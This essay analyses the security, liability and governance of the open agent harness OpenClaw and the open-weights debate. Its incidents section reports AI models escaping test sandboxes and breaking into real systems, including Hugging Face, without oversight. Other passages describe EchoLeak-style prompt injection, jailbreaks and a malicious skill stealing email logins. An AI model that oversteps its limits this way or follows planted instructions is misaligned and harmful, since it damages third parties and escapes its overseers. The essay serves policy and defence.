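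There is little evidence of actual harm so far. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, found that more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it, according to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026). But a month is a short time, and an attacker who runs the model privately leaves no logs with a provider that could reveal the attack. The lack of known attacks is mildly reassuring, but it would be more so for a model that people can use only through a company.

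The report contains almost no criticism of open harnesses, and a criminal can build an agent without OpenClaw. This risk depends on whether the model's weights are open, which OpenClaw's maintainers do not control.

### Replies from people who want open models

Joshua Saxe led technical work on AI security at Meta and has since co-founded a security company. His *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* describes how closed models had helped security. Attackers could open fake accounts and talk a model into helping, but the provider logged everything. If they were caught later, the logs would expose their methods and targets. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released before GLM-5.3, removed that risk because a group could run a capable agent privately on eight data-centre chips.

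In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argues that capable models will spread even if access to them is restricted, so what matters is who adopts them fastest. Defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power and control the software under attack. They also gain more from new tools, because a skilled team of attackers can already get into any organisation it wants. Saxe would therefore give defenders wide access to the best closed models, with monitoring for abuse, and would also have American companies release stronger open models.

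The point about skilled teams is good but doesn't cover every kind of attacker. In the post on GLM-5.2, Saxe expects many others, including fraudsters and ransomware gangs, to gain from private agents. Having many defenders also helps less than it appears to, because each organisation has to install its own fixes. The backlog at Patch the Planet shows how slow that can be even with professional help, and jyn calls deploying the fixes the hard part.

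Saxe also worries that if American companies stop releasing strong open models, people elsewhere will build on Chinese ones, and agents using those models will run commands on production servers. Saxe thinks this danger "dramatically outweighs" the help that American open models would give attackers, but gives no estimate of either. The shift to Chinese models seems to be under way. Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August were Chinese and open-weight.

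The industry letter of 24 July 2026 argues more broadly that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that outsiders can examine open weights and develop safeguards for them, and that a few closed models would be "single points of failure". It also says that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among the signatories and read the letter as an attempt to prevent a government ban. The signers have interests too, since cheap models that run anywhere increase the demand for NVIDIA's chips. Fortune (2026) questioned whether the top AI companies' support was genuine.

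Three days later, NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of companies that will build and share open security tools. Its partners include OpenClaw and Nous Research, which makes Hermes Agent. The main example in NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* is a break-in at Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. When Hugging Face tried to investigate, closed models refused to analyse the malicious code because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to go through more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions.

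This is a strong example of a power in the table hurting someone it was supposed to protect, but it doesn't show that the weights have to be public. Vendors could give vetted defenders a version with fewer refusals, and some do. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that such access exists for defensive research but is much harder to get for academics who study attacks. A company dealing with a break-in may not be able to wait days for approval, and it may not want to send the evidence to a vendor.

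NVIDIA's announcement is less convincing when it says the risks of misuse are not unique to open systems. Closed models have them too, but Fasano and colleagues found that techniques that usually worked on GLM-5.3 failed on safeguarded Claude models. The Alliance is right, though, that an agent's safety depends on its identity checks, permissions and logs as well as its model. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, made the same point to Hall. This is probably the most useful point in the debate for honest operators, and developers of open harnesses have as good a chance as anyone of getting those safeguards right.

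The two camps disagree less than it appears. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not sign the letter, but said in reply that he had never called for a ban on open weights and would not support one. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that he wants the government to test every model, open or closed, above a certain level of capability before release. Amodei doubts that defenders will always come out ahead. In a statement on Anthropic's website, he gives the example of biology, where an attack might need only widely available materials and a defence could take years.

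Testing before release makes more sense for open weights than any later control, because no one can take the weights back once they are released. However, a testing requirement would be hard to apply to a Chinese company. The signatories' best counterargument is that a strict American rule would delay American models while people downloaded Chinese ones.

### When companies lost control of their own models

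In July 2026, during internal testing, a set of OpenAI's own models got out of a sandbox that was supposed to be offline, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Perrigo reports that OpenAI's employees neither directed nor oversaw this, and did not know about it for several days.

Similar cases followed at other companies. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly because they gave too little weight to evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempt to hide what they had done. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

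OpenAI had every power in the first column of the table. It owned the model, the harness and the servers, and could have stopped the run at any moment. For several days this didn't help, because nobody knew the run needed to be stopped. In Anthropic's case, a test machine had a connection it should not have had, a mistake any operator might make. If companies with large security budgets can get this wrong, it seems unfair to treat a badly configured sandbox as a mistake only amateurs using OpenClaw make.

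Some people blame the pace of work. In *Lessons from the hacks* (August 2026), Lambert argues that competition pushes AI companies to keep growing and scaling, and that these incentives are poorly suited to a fast and risky transition. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Saxe discussed a "grad student lab" security culture inside companies racing to ship. Companies also have a commercial reason to be careful, since they may lose customers if they lose control of their models, but so far this has not been enough.

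These incidents are much weaker evidence about the agents that companies sell. They happened during hacking tests, in which the models had been asked to attack something. Test conditions can differ a lot from those of the products. CAISI, for example, switches off the safeguards around closed models to measure their full capabilities, while the public versions keep them on. A customer's office agent also has a different task and different access, so four companies' testing accidents can't show how often it will misbehave.

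They also don't show that open weights would have been safer. The owner of a downloaded model could make the same mistake with the same connection, and might never find out or tell anyone. OpenAI could at least switch off its own models once it knew.

### Flaws that closed agents need not publish

OpenClaw published 535 advisories in less than four months. No closed agent has a public record like that, but this doesn't mean that closed agents have fewer flaws. OpenClaw's maintainers have to publish advisories because operators otherwise won't know that they need to update. A company that repairs a flaw on its own servers can fix it for everyone without disclosing it.

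Sometimes the public learns about a flaw in a closed agent anyway. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security described EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a closed office assistant. An attacker could send an email with planted instructions and get Copilot to leak the victim's data, without the victim clicking on anything. The attack was much like the one with the fake invoice. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything.

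EchoLeak shows that Microsoft's closed agent had the same weakness as an open one, but also that a company with central control can fix such a flaw far faster than OpenClaw's operators update. The flaw is publicly known because outsiders found it and Microsoft acknowledged it. The public doesn't know how many similar flaws companies have found and fixed without disclosing them.

The two kinds of project also count different things. OpenClaw's advisories leave out most prompt injections, while Anthropic invites researchers to submit Claude Fable 5 jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its safeguards forbid) for company review. Anthropic says in its post on the subject that the industry has no agreed way to rate how severe a jailbreak is. Jailbreaks in a model and advisories about a login check can't sensibly be counted in the same total.

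Published totals neither support nor refute the claim that closed agents have the better record, because the number of flaws kept private is unknown. A company could support the claim by publishing every serious flaw it fixed in its agent, with the dates it learned of the flaw and repaired it. The company would probably compare well on repair speed, at least.

### What dependence costs

Operators of open harnesses often rely on a company's model, and the company can change the terms. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped letting its flat-rate Claude subscriptions cover use through outside harnesses such as OpenClaw, so people had to pay extra for it. Anthropic said it had not built the subscriptions for the way those tools use the model. This is believable, since an agent that works all night uses far more computing than a person typing questions. But Anthropic also sells agents that compete with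 OpenClaw, and the change favours them whatever its reason.

Governments can also use a company's control. In mid-2026 the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to American citizens, and Anthropic then suspended access to Fable 5, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 a day later. An agent used by a business outside the United States could therefore stop working because of a government decision in which neither the business nor the model's maker initially had any part.

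Once an operator has downloaded a model, nobody can withdraw it, reprice it, or change it without telling them. Vonk, who often argues for running models locally, considers this the main attraction but concludes that the same property lets attackers remove a model's refusals. A downloaded model also doesn't improve by itself, so if its developer trains a version that is better at ignoring planted instructions, every operator has to download it, just as with a fix to the harness.

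Losing access to a model can weaken an agent's security as well as interrupt its work. Suppose an operator runs ZeroClaw on GPT-5.4 and loses access. The operator can switch the agent to DeepSeek V4 Pro within minutes by changing a setting, and the agent will keep working. But in tests by Li and colleagues, that switch made poisoning attacks more than five times as likely to succeed. An operator who depends on one company's model should choose a fallback in advance, test it with planted instructions, and give the agent less access while it runs on the weaker model.

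## Who answers for an open agent

A business that pays for a model has a contract with the provider and can complain if something goes wrong. People who run OpenClaw have no such contract with its developers, who publish the code under the MIT licence. The licence provides the code "as is", without warranty, and rules out claims against the developers for damage. Most open-source licences have similar terms, since few people would give software away if anyone who ran it could sue them.

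The disclaimer protects the code's developers but doesn't settle whether anyone else is liable. A stranger whom nobody can trace may have written a skill. The model company has a contract with the operator, but the company wrote the terms. A distributor that sells a packaged version may promise support and security fixes, and may be the only party that promises anything. Otherwise, the operator usually bears the loss.

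The maintainers have the most power to prevent harm because they choose the defaults for everyone, but the companies that build on their work have most of the money.

### The OpenClaw Foundation

For its first months, OpenClaw had no organisation behind it. *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success* (Osawa and Drew) describes volunteers trying to keep up with the demands of a fast-changing product. *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026) reports that when OpenAI hired Steinberger in February 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenClaw would be housed in a foundation with OpenAI's continued support.

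The OpenClaw Foundation launched on 8 July 2026 as a 501(c)(3), a type of US non-profit that has no shareholders and cannot pay its surplus to insiders. According to OpenClaw's launch post, the foundation's purpose is to keep the project MIT-licensed, open and independent. The post lists ten full-time staff, six of them engineers. That is a small team for a project that, by its own count, was gaining 4.5 million new agents a week.

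Dave Morin, a venture investor, chairs the Foundation, according to AI Engineer's *OpenClaw*, a profile on a conference organiser's website. The launch post does not list the other directors or explain who appoints them. It is clearer about technical decisions, where "Peter keeps making the calls". A copy of OpenClaw's contributor guide lists Steinberger as "Benevolent Dictator", a half-joking title that open-source projects give a founder with the final say.

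OpenClaw's maintainers handle releases and security from day to day. An AI agent helps them with releases, but it must ask permission under their written instructions before it publishes anything. A person has to start publishing the core package by hand. Under the *Maintainer Handbook*, security issues go to a dedicated channel, and maintainers should not let automated checks replace their judgement. The project's security policy lists Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, as security lead.

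### Sponsors and owners

Steinberger wrote on X that OpenAI had hired him, not OpenClaw, and that the Foundation has "sponsors rather than owners". This is legally right. Nobody holds shares in the Foundation, and OpenAI could not take back code already public under the MIT licence. If the project went wrong, anyone could fork the code and continue it.

But a sponsor can have influence without owning anything. OpenAI employs Steinberger, who makes the technical decisions. It is also a major donor, supports the project's use of AI models, and hosts Claw Labs, a team he leads that works on shared product improvements. If a change would help OpenClaw's users move to a rival's model, Steinberger would have to decide on it while working for a company that might lose customers. The launch post mentions OpenAI's commitment to keep the project independent, but not what would happen if OpenAI broke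 that commitment.

So far the software itself shows little sign of favouritism. OpenClaw still works with many companies' models, and the version 2.0 installer checks for Claude subscriptions as well as ChatGPT ones.

Among the other sponsors, NVIDIA offers NemoClaw, and Microsoft has built Scout, an agent for businesses, on OpenClaw's technology. Red Hat, which sells open-source software to companies, employs a core maintainer and announced its sponsorship in September (Watt, 2026, *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future*). All of them have good reason to want flaws in the core code fixed, because their products inherit them, but less reason to want strict defaults in the free version, since extra security is part of what they offer.

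That is a possible conflict of interest, but it doesn't show that a sponsor has acted on one. In GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, Steinberger gives a simpler explanation for the loose defaults. He finds it hard to balance convenience and safety, and users complained when the maintainers tightened restrictions on the agent's workspace.

The largest donor is the University of Michigan, which has no obvious commercial stake in a rival agent. Another major donor is Offline Holdings, and Morin founded a venture firm called Offline Ventures. If the two are connected, the Foundation should say so, though such a connection would not be unusual for a young charity. The launch post gives no donation amounts.

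Some open-source foundations have written rules that give board seats to sponsors. *How many open source board seats can sponsorship buy?* (Robertson, 2026) found two among the nine organisations it examined, which did not include OpenClaw's. At the PHP Foundation, which supports a programming language, sponsors held six of ten seats in November and could have held seven, enough to win a two-thirds vote alone. At OpenJS, a foundation for JavaScript projects, sponsors held at least four of eight.

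Rules like these give sponsors more formal power than a donation does, but outsiders can see how many seats sponsors hold, which is easier than measuring influence that comes through the founder's job. A published rule that Steinberger steps aside from decisions in which OpenAI has a direct interest would do more for the Foundation's credibility than another promise of independence.

The Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, formed in December 2025, looks after several projects, including goose, an open-source agent from the payments company Block. According to its *Governing Board*, the chair works at Amazon Web Services, the treasurer works at Google, and the members include an OpenAI employee. The chair was previously president of the Apache Software Foundation for four years.

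Here rival companies watch one another, so no single employer has the control that OpenAI could have over OpenClaw. But the companies all sell AI products, and they may agree on things that don't suit users. The board also leaves technical decisions to the individual projects, so it would not choose goose's defaults. OpenClaw's arrangement may well be better for an urgent security fix, because one person can decide quickly.

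### What EU law requires

The main EU law here is *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act. It puts most duties on manufacturers, which for software usually means whoever supplies it commercially. They must assess the risks, design the product securely and fix its flaws. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act treats non-profits that look after free software more lightly. It calls them open-source software stewards if they give sustained support to software meant for commercial use and play a main part in keeping it going. The OpenClaw Foundation seems to fit, since it pays maintainers, and Microsoft and NVIDIA build on the code. Donations from those companies alone do not make its work commercial.

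A steward must have a documented cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and report flaws that attackers are exploiting in software it helps to develop. The authorities cannot fine it for breaking these rules. OpenClaw already has a written security policy and publishes advisories, so the extra work should be modest. The role is new, though, and Rybczynska (2025) notes in *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act* that many questions about a steward's responsibilities are still open.

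One of those questions is when stewards have to start reporting. The wording of the Act points to 11 December 2027, so the Foundation probably has no duty to report under it yet. Manufacturers' reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 under one article, while a separate article extends reporting to stewards from the later date. Hannes Snellman's *Art. 24 CRA*, a copy of the steward article, also gives the December date. However, TechTarget includes stewards in the September date, and NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a government page, refers to "all entities".

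A company that sells a hardened version has much more to do. It must already send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, and fuller details within 72 hours. From December 2027 it must also provide security support, normally for at least five years. OpenClaw's maintainers support their most stable release line for as little as a month, so the company would have to do years of maintenance itself or keep moving its customers to newer versions. It may have little time to prepare, because the Open Source Initiative's *EU AI Act and CRA* gives 30 October 2027 as the expected date for some of the standards, six weeks before the main duties begin.

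The Act could also help the original project. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component should tell the maintainers and, where applicable, give them its fix. Steinberger told GitHub that companies usually do not try to contribute back and often just maintain their own fork.

A hobbyist who publishes a free fork is outside the Act, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the law firm Orrick's summary of non-binding guidance from the European Commission. The hobbyist can add a donation link or sell support separately and still be outside the Act, but charging for the fork itself would make them a manufacturer. A small business is exempt from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, but it must still meet the other duties.

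A company that gives software away can still fall under the manufacturer rules. Orrick explains that free software can count as commercial if it helps its supplier make money from other products. NVIDIA might therefore count as a manufacturer of NemoClaw if a regulator decided that the free package was a way to sell chips.

Software that runs only on a company's servers generally falls outside the Act because users never install it. Someone who sells OpenClaw to run on customers' own machines can therefore have heavier duties under the Act than a rival who hosts the same agent for them. Other EU rules cover larger cloud providers.

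The new Product Liability Directive deals with compensation. It makes manufacturers strictly liable, so an injured person has to prove a defect and the damage it caused, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The lack of a security update can count as a defect. The Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and each member state has to write it into national law.

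Free software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, which should cover both the Foundation and the hobbyist. A company that builds the same code into a product it sells is liable for defects in that code. Copying the MIT disclaimer does not remove this liability, because contract terms cannot exclude it.

The law covers injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for work. It does not cover purely financial losses or breaches of privacy by themselves. Someone whose agent deleted their family photos might therefore have a claim against a commercial supplier, but they would need to rely on another law if the agent leaked their private letters.

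The EU's AI Act also exempts AI systems released under open-source licences, unless they are put to prohibited uses or are high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. The exemption leaves some transparency duties in place, including the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI when this is not obvious. That duty could easily apply to an agent that writes to strangers on its owner's behalf.

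An operator can also take on a maker's duties. A company that turned a general-purpose OpenClaw agent into a tool for ranking job applicants could become the provider of a high-risk system. The EU is phasing in the duties for providers of such systems. People who use an agent only for personal purposes do not have an operator's duties under the AI Act.

| EU law | OpenClaw Foundation | Company selling a hardened version | Hobbyist's free fork |
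|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Probably a steward, with light duties from December 2027 and no fines | A manufacturer, with reporting duties now and the rest from December 2027 | Outside the Act |
| Product Liability Directive | Exempt if it supplies the code non-commercially | Liable for covered damage, including from defects in OpenClaw's code | Exempt |
| AI Act | Exempt apart from the limits above | No exemption if the version is closed; duties depend on its use | Exempt apart from the limits above |

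### China and the United States

In March 2026 the Chinese government moved to restrict the use of OpenClaw in state agencies, state-owned companies and banks. It cited data leaks, unauthorised deletion of data and excessive energy use. Around the same time, local governments in several technology and manufacturing hubs announced support, including subsidies, for businesses that build on OpenClaw.

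These policies conflict less than they seem to, since a government can reasonably want a new industry and still keep an agent with loose defaults off a bank's computers. The restrictions bar certain operators from running the software but require nothing of the project. They protect sensitive offices quickly, but not families or small shops.

The United States has concentrated on voluntary standards. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, announced an initiative on standards for AI agents. It supports industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. Projects can take part and follow the results but don't have to, and operators have no new duties.

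Good standards could still matter in a contract or in court, because a buyer or a judge could compare a supplier's product with them. Singapore's case study, discussed earlier, may be more useful to operators now because it describes what to set up.

### A stolen mailbox

Suppose a self-employed bookkeeper in Dublin installs the free version of OpenClaw, keeps the default settings and connects a work email account. The bookkeeper then installs a skill from ClawHub, advertised as a way to sort receipts. The skill contains a script that copies the email login and sends it to a thief. The thief downloads the mailbox, then writes to a client from the bookkeeper's address with new bank details for an unpaid invoice. The client sends €4,000 to the thief.

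Several parties could have stopped this. ClawHub's scanner might have blocked the skill. The maintainers could have turned on the sandbox by default, which would have stopped the script if the sandbox kept the login out of reach. The model company might have noticed an odd instruction, but only if the instruction passed through the model. The bookkeeper could have given the agent a separate account with only receipts in it.

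| Party | Must they report it? | Might they pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Skill's author (the thief) | No useful duty | Yes, if anyone finds them |
| OpenClaw Foundation | Probably not | Probably not |
| Model company | Probably not, if its own systems were not involved | Unlikely |
| Bookkeeper | Yes, if the theft puts clients' data at risk | Quite possibly |
| Client | Not under these laws, but should tell the bank | Quite possibly |

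Under EU data protection law, the bookkeeper normally has 72 hours to tell the Irish data protection authority. If the risk to clients is high, the bookkeeper must tell them too. A household that lost only its own private mail would not have these duties.

The Foundation probably does not have to report anything. The thief used a malicious skill, not a flaw in OpenClaw's code. The Foundation's reporting duties as a steward do not seem to have begun, and when they do, they will cover incidents only on systems it provides for developing the software. Lawyers could disagree about whether ClawHub is such a system. The Foundation is also unlikely to count as the skill's distributor, because hosting software in an open repository does not by itself make the host a commercial supplier under the Act.

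The €4,000 is harder to recover. The client approved the payment, so the bank may refuse a refund, and the client and the bookkeeper may argue about whether the invoice is still unpaid. The Product Liability Directive would not help, because the Foundation supplies OpenClaw for free and the loss is purely financial. The bookkeeper could try to sue the Foundation for negligence, but that would probably mean a costly case against an American charity over a skill that a stranger wrote, and the licence's disclaimer would be an obvious defence.

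If the bookkeeper had bought a hardened version from a company, that company would probably have to report the theft. The Cyber Resilience Act treats an incident as severe if it affects the product's security and leads to malicious code running on a user's system. The company would have to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the incident and tell affected users what they could do. The Product Liability Directive still would not cover the €4,000, so any compensation would depend mostly on the contract. Before paying extra for security, a buyer should therefore check what the contract offers after a theft.

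The Foundation could have protected this bookkeeper and many others by changing one default, yet it would probably bear none of the losses that resulted from leaving it unchanged. Making it pay for every loss would be a poor solution, because a charity with ten staff could not afford it and volunteers might leave. Requiring it to warn everyone who had installed a skill, once ClawHub found the skill to be malicious, would cost far less. A prompt warning might have let the bookkeeper change the password before the client paid.
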